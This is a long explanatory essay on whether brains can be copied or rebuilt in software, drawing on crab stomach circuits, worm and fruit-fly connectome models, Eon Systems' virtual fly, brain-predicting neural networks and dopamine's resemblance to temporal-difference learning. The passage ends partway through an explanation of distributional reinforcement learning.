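Lobsters and crabs chew their food after swallowing it, with teeth inside the stomach. A small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion produces the chewing rhythm, which repeats about every ten seconds, and a faster rhythm that filters the chewed food. In the Jonah crab, 22 of the ganglion's 26 neurons take part in these rhythms, according to *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*. The ganglion keeps working in a dish, and researchers have studied it for decades.

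The filtering rhythm, known as the pyloric rhythm, involves three main groups of neurons that fire in turn: PD, LP and PY, named after the muscles they control. Recordings from 99 lobsters give this average timetable, which repeats every 1.51 seconds:

| Neurons | Start firing | Stop firing |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 s | 0.58 s |
| LP | 0.80 s | 1.20 s |
| PY | 1.14 s | 1.67 s, just after the next PD burst begins |

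Researchers can also explain roughly how the circuit does this. A pacemaker neuron fires in bursts on its own and makes the PD neurons fire with it. Each burst inhibits the LP and PY neurons, which rebound and fire when it ends. LP fires first because most of the inhibition it receives fades quickly, while PY receives a kind that fades more slowly.

This outline leaves out the strength of each synapse, or connection between neurons, and each neuron's own mixture of ion channels, the pores that let electric current through its membrane. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set these values to get the right rhythm.

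They built a simplified circuit of three model neurons, one for each group, joined by seven synapses. They used five versions of the PD neuron, five of LP and six of PY, each with different ion channels, which makes 150 combinations of neurons. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to so strong that it almost completely controlled the receiving cell's voltage, which makes 135,000 combinations of strengths. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits, which took a cluster of computers several months.

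| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The three neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measurements of the rhythm also fall within the range of real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 circuits that passed the strict test included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with almost identical rhythms, though every setting they compare differs at least threefold between the two. Even within groups of circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10% on all 15 measurements, most of the synapses varied over the full range.

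The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was weak in nearly all the successful circuits. It is also weak in real lobsters, so the model correctly showed that this synapse's strength matters.

### No single correct blueprint

A blueprint normally gives one value for each part, with a small tolerance. Most of this circuit can't be specified that way, because the right strength for one synapse depends on the other synapses and on the cells. The combination of settings still matters a great deal, since nearly 98% of the circuits failed. A researcher who averaged the settings of many healthy animals might end up with a circuit that doesn't work.

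The simulations also show how much a wiring map can leave out. Prinz and colleagues describe circuits with the same synapses at the same strengths that produce completely different activity because their neurons have different ion channels. In one of these circuits, the LP neuron fires continuously and the other two neurons are silent.

The explanation by a pacemaker and two delayed rebounds holds despite all this variation. It describes the algorithm, which the half a million successful circuits carry out through different mechanisms. This supports the building claim, since a programmer needs the algorithm and can ignore the settings of any particular lobster. The variation makes it harder to copy a brain without understanding it, because measurements from different animals may not fit together.

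The physicists Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how real nervous systems are built. Their objection is fair, because a model can show that varied circuits would work without showing that animals have them. But there is fairly good evidence that animals do. The Transmitter's report *In hot water* describes measurements from Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University in which the mixture of ion channels in the same type of neuron differed from crab to crab. The ratios between certain channels stayed the same, which fits the idea that settings have to suit one another.

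Later simulations using other methods gave similar results. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, artificial evolution produced a set of simpler pyloric circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing. Across the set, seven of the 15 settings varied over more than 94% of their permitted range.

Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested whether a circuit is disrupted more by changes to its synapses or to the ion channels within its cells. They generated 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but very different settings, then altered each one at random thousands of times. All 100 tolerated changes to their synapses better. Neuroscientists usually explain a circuit's behaviour by its synapses, and a connectome records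 synapses but not the mixture of channels. Fournier and colleagues expect the same result in other rhythmic circuits, but they note that the stomach circuit's synapses are all inhibitory and that the cortex might behave differently.

### What happens when the water warms up

The differences between healthy animals' circuits show under stress. Crabs are cold-blooded, and warming changes the speed of each process in a neuron by a different amount. Even so, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) report in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* that between 7°C and 23°C the rhythm gets faster, but each of the three groups of neurons starts and stops at the same fraction of the cycle. The coupling between the filtering and chewing rhythms also withstands changes in temperature, according to Powell, Haddad and colleagues in *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator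 circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*.

The rhythm usually breaks down, or "crashes", above about 23°C, but the exact temperature and the type of cell that fails first vary from crab to crab. Two circuits that look the same in cool water can therefore be quite different. *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations* (Hampton, Kedia and Marder, 2024) reports that very acid or alkaline water hardly affected the rhythm at first but made it crash at a lower temperature.

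The temperature limits also shift. The Transmitter reports that Mara Rue, then a student of Marder's, heated one crab's neurons to 40°C, the highest her equipment could go, and could not make them crash. She and Marder looked back through about 20 years of records and found that neurons of crabs from warmer seas crashed at higher temperatures on average. Either the animals adjust, or the less hardy ones die before anyone catches them. Marder said "I don't think anyone has the foggiest idea" how neurons adapt to warmth over the long term.

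*Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network* describes the origin of even the basic rhythm as "still not rigorously understood". Most of these neurons fire chaotically in isolation, and the regular rhythm appears only when they inhibit one another. This may explain why some simulated circuits worked well with certain synapses set to zero, since the model neurons all fired regularly to begin with. In a real ganglion, a synapse that looks redundant may be what keeps chaotic cells firing in rhythm.

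### The pulses that release milk

Understanding a biological system from its parts up can take a long time, as it did with the neurons that control milk release in mammals. While a baby suckles, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire together in a short burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the breast release milk.

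This function is easy to state, and the neurons are unusually easy to record from. Yet Gareth Leng and other researchers needed decades to explain how the neurons produce synchronised pulses, which a 2008 computer model finally reproduced. In that model, the neurons release oxytocin and endocannabinoids, another type of signalling chemical, from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as only receiving signals. The chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a synapse, so a map of the synapses would not have revealed their route.

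The researchers at least knew what output they were aiming for, so if a model failed to produce a burst every few minutes, they could tell that something was missing. They would not have this check for a brain circuit whose function nobody knows.

### Can a programmer ignore the mechanism?

The stomach circuit is Byrnes's main example of a circuit that people can rewrite once they know its purpose, because a programmer can produce a rhythm "in one line of Python". The filtering rhythm has three overlapping parts, so it needs a little more than one line, but a beginner could program the lobsters' timetable in a few minutes. A timer for oxytocin pulses would be just as easy.

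One can reply that the rhythm is only part of what the circuit does, and that a fixed timetable does not do the rest. The circuit also has to keep going through cold and heat, through damage, and through years of growth in which the animal and its neurons get much larger. Prinz and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the gene for one ion channel and the neurons compensated by changing the amounts of others. Hormones also alter the circuit's activity depending on whether the animal has fed.

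An experiment from Marder's laboratory comes close to testing the replacement. Jacquerie, DiMartino and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation of the effects of temperature on a motor system*, recorded the nerve, the muscle's voltage and the muscle's contraction together as they warmed the preparation. The nerve kept its rhythm, but the contractions weakened and were the first to fail. The team then stimulated the muscle artificially. When it was warm, the slow rhythm that suits a cold crab produced weak contractions, and the faster rhythm of a warm crab partly restored them. The circuit's speeding up in the heat therefore helps the stomach keep working, though it could be mistaken for a mere side effect of chemistry. A program that kept to the average timetable would have lost this benefit.

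That is a valid objection to the one-line program, but a weaker one to Byrnes's general view. A programmer who knew about the muscle could add a temperature sensor and a second line that shortens the cycle as the water warms. Much of the circuit's other robustness compensates for problems that come from being made of neurons. Heat affects each type of ion channel differently, so neurons need to keep their channels balanced, and they also need to keep working as they grow. A computer's clock hardly changes between 7°C and 23°C, so the program runs reliably across that range without the elaborate mechanism the crab needs.

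It is hard to know when the list of requirements is complete. Nobody could have inferred the need for a faster rhythm from the lobsters' timetable, and only an experiment on the muscle revealed it. This circuit is one of the simplest in neuroscience and everyone agrees on its function, yet researchers were still adding to the description of that function in 2026. A circuit deep in the human brain has no muscle attached, and it sends its output to other circuits whose requirements are mostly unknown.

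A program that keeps time at 30°C already does better than most Jonah crabs in that respect, and writing it takes no knowledge of how evolution would have raised their limit. Improving the living circuit would be much harder. Fournier and colleagues found that each model circuit has its own weak points, so a change that makes one crab hardier could make another's circuit crash sooner. To avoid that, an engineer would need to measure the particular animal's circuit settings, which can't be learned from the history of the species.

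## The worm and the fruit fly, from wiring map to working model

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is transparent, about a millimetre long, and has 302 neurons in its whole nervous system. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of how these neurons connect, the first connectome of any animal. They made it by cutting worms into thin slices, photographing the slices through an electron microscope and tracing the neurons by hand from one picture to the next.

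Researchers have this worm's connectome but haven't managed to explain or copy its nervous system, which suggests that a connectome isn't enough to do either. According to *Light, heat, action*, a review of how neurons control fruit flies' behaviour, the map can't explain what the worm does because its internal state and past experience change how well its connections work.

### What a wiring map leaves out

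Researchers make a connectome from images of dead tissue. The images show each neuron's shape and where it meets others, but much of what determines a neuron's effect is hard or impossible to see.

| Missing or uncertain | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Sign of a connection | One neuron may excite another or inhibit it |
| Strength of a connection | The number and size of synapses are only a rough guide to their effect |
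| Electrical properties of each cell | Model stomach circuits with identical synapses behave differently if their ion channels differ |
| Electrical synapses | Current can pass directly between two cells, and fly maps don't yet show where |
| Signals outside synapses | Some chemicals drift through the tissue and affect cells that have no direct connection |
| Change over time | A map records one moment, but experience keeps altering the brain |

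The neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann raised several of these points in 2013. More than a decade later, fly maps still did not record electrical synapses or whether each synapse excites or inhibits, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, so anyone building a model from them has to add information or make assumptions.

A wiring map also misses slow changes inside cells, such as those in the insular cortex that seem to let an animal link a new taste with sickness hours later (conditioned taste aversion). Suppose one rat drank saccharin this morning and another drank water. Their wiring could be identical at noon, in which case a model built from it would predict the same behavior for both. But if both became sick in the afternoon, only the rat that drank saccharin would learn to avoid it.

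This is a bigger problem for copying a brain than for programming one from an explanation. Someone copying the rat's brain would have to discover the chemical change, find out which cells undergo it and measure how long it lasts. A programmer who knew what the change was for could store a list of recent tastes and their times, and check it whenever the animal felt sick. But the programmer would still have to know that the brain links events so far apart in time.

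### Measuring the worm's signals directly

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring map predicts the way signals travel. They used worms with two genetic changes, one that let a pulse of light activate a chosen neuron and one that made neurons glow when active. They activated one neuron at a time and watched which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head by combining data from many worms.

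The measured signals differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring. To find out why, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, small molecules that can spread beyond the synapse and act on any cell with a matching receptor. Some signals disappeared, many of them between neurons with no direct connection. Some of the lost signals had taken less than a second, so chemicals outside the synapses can act quickly as well as slowly change the worm's state. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

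Biologists can map these hidden routes by finding out which neurons make a neuropeptide and which have its receptor. But even a perfect wiring map of the worm would leave them out.

*An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the most detailed models of the worm. It includes 136 of the 302 neurons and a soft simulated body, which wriggles towards food in a zigzag. The wiring map does not give the strengths of the connections, so the researchers adjusted these until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model reproduces one kind of behaviour, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes worm models in general as reproducing specific behaviours. Researchers have proposed using light to measure how every neuron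 in the worm turns its inputs into outputs, which would supply much of what modellers now have to guess.

### A simple model of a whole fly brain

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 140,000 neurons in its brain, and the FlyWire Consortium completed the first connectome of an adult female's brain in 2023. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned that map into a working model with very few extra assumptions. They used a standard simplification called a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, in which each cell adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and fires if the total gets high enough. It works as follows:

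1. **Rest.** Each neuron's state is a voltage, which starts at −52 millivolts (mV).
2. **Input.** When a neuron fires, the impulse reaches its partners 1.8 milliseconds later. It changes each partner's input by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two cells, upwards if the connection is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The map does not show which it is, so software infers the neurotransmitter from the microscope images.
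3. **Leak.** The input fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back towards rest more slowly. If *v* is the voltage and *g* is the remaining input, then
   - 20 ms × d*v*/d*t* = −52 mV − *v* + *g*
   - 5 ms × d*g*/d*t* = −*g*
4. **Firing.** At −45 mV the neuron fires. Its voltage returns to −52 mV, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

Solving the two equations shows that one impulse raises the voltage by at most 16% of the input it delivers, because the input fades before the voltage can fully respond. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, so one impulse can make it fire only by arriving through at least about 162 synapses. With fewer synapses, several impulses have to arrive close together.

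Every neuron follows these rules with the same constants, and the cells differ only in their connections and signs. Shiu and colleagues had to tune only one number, the 0.275 mV. They left out the cells' shapes, their different ion channels, hormones and learning.

Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity as it spread. It reached neurons that help extend the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds. The Transmitter reports that silencing those neurons in living flies stopped them from extending the proboscis in response to sugar. The team also used the model to predict which other neurons would trigger feeding movements, then tested the predictions by activating those neurons with light in real flies. When they switched on the model's neurons that sense touch on the antennae, the activity spread to a known circuit for grooming the antennae.

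The company Eon Systems later announced, in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. This figure depends heavily on which cases it covers. If most neurons in a test have no effect on the proboscis, a model that always predicts "no movement" will also get most of them right. The silencing experiment is stronger evidence because it tested whether neurons the model had identified were necessary for the behaviour.

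The model makes reverse engineering faster. Silencing a neuron in a computer takes minutes, and Sebastian Seung, one of the connectome's creators, says the map has cut years from the search for neurons involved in a behaviour. But John Tuthill of the University of Washington points out that most published models predict simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings. A feeding reflex is also a favourable test for Shiu and colleagues' model, which doesn't include internal states such as hunger. A real fly's response to sugar depends on how hungry it is.

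### Using a task to fill in the gaps

Shiu and colleagues filled in the information missing from the map by giving every cell the same simple properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead worked out the missing values from the task the circuit performs. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, which contains 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons.

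The connectome showed which cells connect and by how many synapses, but not how quickly each type of cell reacts, how active it is at rest, or how strong a single synapse is between one type and another. The researchers assumed that cells of the same type share the same values, which left 734 unknown numbers. They then used ordinary machine learning to adjust these numbers until the network could detect how things were moving in film clips. The training used no recordings of activity in a fly's brain.

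The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the simulated cells with measurements from 26 earlier studies of living flies. The simulated activity matched the measurements almost entirely, according to The Transmitter. The networks correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as the fly's basic motion detectors. The results also suggested that some other cells compute motion, but nobody had yet checked this.

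The method works because few settings of those 734 numbers make this wiring good at seeing motion. Researchers could therefore use their knowledge of the function to infer details of the mechanism that they could not see with a microscope. This is encouraging for the building claim, but the method works only where researchers already know the function, as they do for motion vision.

Some predictions from connectomes have also failed. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University recorded from many types of cell in the medulla, another part of the fly's visual system. Models usually predicted correctly whether a cell preferred light or dark spots, but many wrongly assumed that a larger neuron responds to a proportionally larger part of the visual field. Cell types that shared some of their connections also did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin compares these simulations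 to a pointillist painting, which is a good picture from a distance but unreliable dot by dot.

Currier thinks adding recorded activity will improve the models, but this may mean following the wiring map less closely. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory finds that the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it is to train to match behaviour and recordings. A connectome comes from one fly, whose wiring differs slightly from other flies', so a model that reproduces it exactly may copy that fly's quirks along with the general principles.

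### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and millions of people saw the posts.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest description. The team joined several existing models:

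| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' model, built from the connectome |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, built from the connectome and trained on a task |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, an earlier model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements | Controllers that had learned to imitate the movements of real flies |
| Links between brain and body | Chosen by hand |

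The program alternates between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Sugar or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates the resulting neural activity. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. DNa01 and DNa02 neurons control steering, and oDN1 neurons control forward speed. The controllers turn these commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next. The visual model lights up in the video, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

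So the connectome helps determine whether the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but not how its six legs move. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict a lot about where the car will go without modelling the engine. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which work in overlapping groups, but the model uses only a handful.

Neuroscientists objected that the video would look much the same even if the brain model were badly wrong. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body that can already walk can turn almost any signal into something that looks like behaviour. In such a simple world, three rules would do nearly as well as 140,000 neurons: groom when dusty, eat when there is sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food.

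Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team made the same point with an experiment, described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to train an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's leg muscles. The combined model learned to walk on six legs, even though worms have no legs.

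The sphinx shows that realistic walking is poor evidence for a realistic brain, because training can make use of almost any network with varied enough activity. It does not test Eon's fly directly, since Eon chose the links between brain and body by hand. A direct test would be to scramble the fly's connectome and check whether the behaviour changes. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, said that without more detail from Eon nobody could tell whether its fly was more accurate than one with a random network.

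Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did compare the fly's wiring with alternatives. They used the connectome of an adult fly's whole brain to control a simulated body and trained it by reinforcement learning to perform several kinds of movement. It needed less experience than the other networks they tried. The fly's wiring therefore seems to contain something useful for controlling a fly's body, even though a worm's wiring can be trained to do it too. The trained controller may not work as a fly's brain does, because a network that learns faster could still arrive at many different solutions.

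Part of the dispute was about the word "upload", which suggests that the computer contains a particular fly. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also matches the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary does not mention, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the person's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

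The leg movements in Eon's fly are clearly simulation. Its brain model is at least an attempt at emulation, because sugar triggers feeding through pathways in the map that nobody programmed. Carboncopies would also want to see whether the neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, whether the model has a fly's internal sense of direction, and whether it carries any of an individual fly's memories. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, accepts that the virtual fly is not a full copy and says he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

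Eon's fly is also relevant to Hanson's idea that people could copy a brain without understanding it. The brain model stops at the neck, and to go beyond that the team had to know what particular neurons do. They could use the neuron DNa02 for steering only because earlier researchers had worked out that it steers the fly.

### Larger maps and larger brains

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. The cord has about 20,000 neurons, and about 1,300 descending and 1,800 ascending neurons link it to the brain. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (September 2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and cord, which took a decade to make. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Modellers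 can use these maps to replace borrowed walking controllers with the fly's own circuits, though they will still have to guess many of the cells' electrical properties.

Having maps of both sexes also helps with the problem of copying one individual's accidents. Differences between the male and female maps, such as a neuron's two extra branches in the male, may help explain courtship or aggression. In regions that don't differ by sex, researchers can see how much two individuals vary.

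For vertebrates, Google and Harvard researchers are preparing a map of a young zebrafish's brain that includes the molecular types of its cells. Google has also released early data on both the wiring and the electrical activity of the same fish. Such data are valuable because one animal's activity may not match another's wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets with both from one individual as exceptionally rare.

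Tracing has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron was about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. The table below shows what tracing larger brains would cost at $100 per neuron, using neuron counts from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Cost of a map at $100 per neuron |
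|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion |

These sums illustrate scale, and the real costs could be higher or lower. Correcting the software's tracing mistakes by hand is slow because mammalian neurons are large and have complicated shapes, but better software and methods that label each neuron with its own combination of proteins could remove much of that work. The amount of image data is another problem, since imaging even a small mammal's brain can produce about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

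Running a model of that size is closer to possible. *Scale Without Mechanism* describes plans to use the JUPITER supercomputer to simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the scale of the human cerebral cortex. Storing one four-byte number for each connection would take 400 terabytes, which helps explain why Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and the links between chips a tighter limit than processing speed. But without a map of a human cortex, researchers would have to guess most of those connections. The largest detailed models are much smaller. The Allen Institute cites one of 230,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.3% of the mouse's brain.

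Recording activity will probably stay harder than mapping structure. No method has yet captured every impulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even the worm's. For a large brain, researchers would have to infer what most cells do from their shape, connections and molecules, which they cannot yet do reliably.

The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expected emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly within three to eight years and of a human in a few decades. The worm's wiring map is 40 years old and its emulation is still unfinished, which is a reason for caution about such forecasts. But very few people have worked on the problem, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 are pursuing brain emulation directly.

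### Does a model that predicts the brain explain it?

Researchers can also model a brain without a wiring map, by training a large neural network on recordings of brain activity until it can predict how a brain will respond to something new. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a network that Andreas Tolias of Stanford University and colleagues trained on the activity of mice watching action films. The network then predicted how neurons would respond to other images. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a network that predicts human brain activity in response to sights and sounds.

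Stanford announced a much larger effort, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, in November 2026. The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) reports that the project intends to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years. The university has not disclosed the budget. The project will use magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Neither method records individual neurons across the brain, so the digital twin would predict the brain's responses but would not be a brain emulation.

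Brunton and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault debated the value of such models in *The Journal of Neuroscience* that month. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Featured Panel Sessions* (2026), Brunton argues that brains evolved to control bodies and that studying the two separately limits what researchers can learn, while Mineault argues that large models and shared data will allow researchers to move from predicting brain activity to understanding its mechanisms.

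The best argument for Brunton's position is that the purpose of neural activity often lies outside the brain. A model trained only on recordings from the crab's stomach nerve could perfectly predict that the nerve's rhythm speeds up in warm water, without revealing that the muscle needs the faster rhythm. An animal's movements also change what it senses next, and recordings from a mouse held still in front of a film miss this feedback.

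The best argument for Mineault's view is that an accurate model allows experiments that no animal could survive or sit through. Researchers can show the model millions of images, silence any part of it and use the results to choose a few experiments on real brains. Such models have already produced findings about mechanism. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used a digital twin to work out which visual features each neuron prefers, then compared the results with a wiring map of the same mouse and found that neurons with similar preferences were more likely to connect. Some models also transfer what they learn from one animal to another, which The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* takes as a sign that different brains share common patterns of activity.

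"You can't explain one black box with another black box," Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). This is a little too strong, because an artificial network is much easier to examine than a brain. Researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly. But this only helps if the network reaches its predictions the way the brain does, and accurate predictions do not guarantee that. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their positions well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

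An explanation is also easier to apply to a new problem. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* cites drift-diffusion models, in which evidence for a choice builds up until it reaches a threshold. Psychologists devised them to describe how people make quick decisions, and neuroscientists later used them to explain why certain neurons fire faster and faster before a choice. Neuroscientists could not have learned where to look in the brain from a table of stimuli and responses from the original experiments, however accurate.

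The same limitation matters for improving a brain. A network trained on how ordinary people respond to films has no settings for the strength of a synapse or the number of cells in a region, so it cannot predict the effects of changing them. Shiu and colleagues' fly model is far less accurate about most of what a brain does, but it has these settings. An engineer can double the strength of a connection in the model, see what the simulated fly does, and then check the result in a living fly.

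## Dopamine and reward prediction, a brain mechanism that runs as software

The best evidence for the building claim at the level of a single algorithm did not depend on a wiring map. Dopamine is a chemical signal that clusters of midbrain neurons send to many other parts of the brain. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that these neurons behave as if they were running temporal-difference learning, a method of predicting rewards that computer scientists had already programmed.

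### Learning from the next prediction

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of rain on Saturday each day, giving 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. She could wait until Saturday and compare every forecast with the weather. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proposed correcting Monday's forecast on Tuesday instead, by moving it towards 75%. Tuesday's forecast uses newer information, so it is usually better. The forecaster no longer has to remember a week of forecasts, and Sutton argued that the method also gives more accurate predictions on most real problems.

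When the method is applied to rewards, the learner predicts the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. If its predictions were perfect, the current one would equal the reward it receives now plus the discounted next prediction. Any difference is the error:

error = reward now + γ × next prediction − current prediction

The discount, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away. The learner adds a fraction of the error to the current prediction, then repeats this at the next step.

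For example, a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment, a short pause follows, and then a drop of juice arrives, which counts as a reward of 1. The learner has one prediction for the tone and one for the pause, and both start at 0. It corrects each prediction by half the error, and γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. **First trial.** The juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The prediction for the pause rises to 0.5.
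2. **Second trial.** When the tone gives way to the pause, the prediction jumps from 0 to 0.5. This is an error of 0.5, which raises the prediction for the tone to 0.25. The juice is now only half a surprise, and its error of 0.5 raises the prediction for the pause to 0.75.
3. **Third trial.** The tone itself now causes an error of 0.25, because the learner expected nothing just before it. Further training can't remove this error, since nothing announces the tone.

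| Trial | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 11, without juice | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

By the tenth trial, nearly all of the error has moved from the juice to the tone. When no juice arrives on the eleventh, the error is −1 at the moment the juice was due.

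### From animal learning to a program, then to neurons

The idea that errors drive learning came from experiments on animals. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed the idea as a formula, but the formula treated each trial as a single event, so it could not represent when a reward would come.

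Engineers had used a form of temporal-difference learning earlier. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next one. Sutton and Andrew Barto brought such methods into psychology in the early 1980s, and Sutton published a proof in 1988 that the predictions settle on the right values in certain simple cases.

Meanwhile, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz was recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe three patterns:

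- **Unexpected juice:** the neurons fire a short burst just after it arrives.
- **Juice that a light predicts:** after several days of training, the neurons fire when the light comes on and no longer respond to the juice.
- **Predicted juice that fails to arrive:** firing drops below its normal rate at the time the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

These patterns match the first, tenth and eleventh trials in the table. Nothing happens in the room at the moment of the drop, so the neurons can only be responding to the difference between what the monkey expected and what it got.

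Schultz had published recordings of dopamine neurons since 1986, but for years neuroscientists struggled to explain why the responses changed with training. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) recognised the algorithm in them. The algorithm was therefore known before it was found in the brain, and it explained the recordings. Montague later recalled that journals had rejected the study seven times, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society.

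The theory also made new predictions. If one light always precedes a second light, which precedes juice, a trained monkey's neurons should respond only to the first light. If the experimenter then leaves out the second light, firing should drop when that light was due, even though it is not itself a reward.

Schultz and colleagues had to guess part of the mechanism. A learner can only predict when juice will arrive if it keeps track of the time since the light. Their model does this by giving every cue a series of internal markers, one for each time step after the cue appears. They admitted that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain does this, and their guess later became central to the dispute over the theory.

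### An improvement devised for software, then found in mice

Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts only the average reward. If a character in a video game will either clear a gap or fall into it, the average matches neither outcome. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) describes a program that learns how likely each amount of reward is. Its median score on a set of Atari games was 178%, where 100% is human performance. The mean was 701%, but a few games with very high scores inflated it.

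*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) introduced a version that is closer to the original algorithm. It uses many predictors, which differ in how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. In a simple form of the method:

- A predictor that gives both kinds of error equal weight settles at 5, the average.
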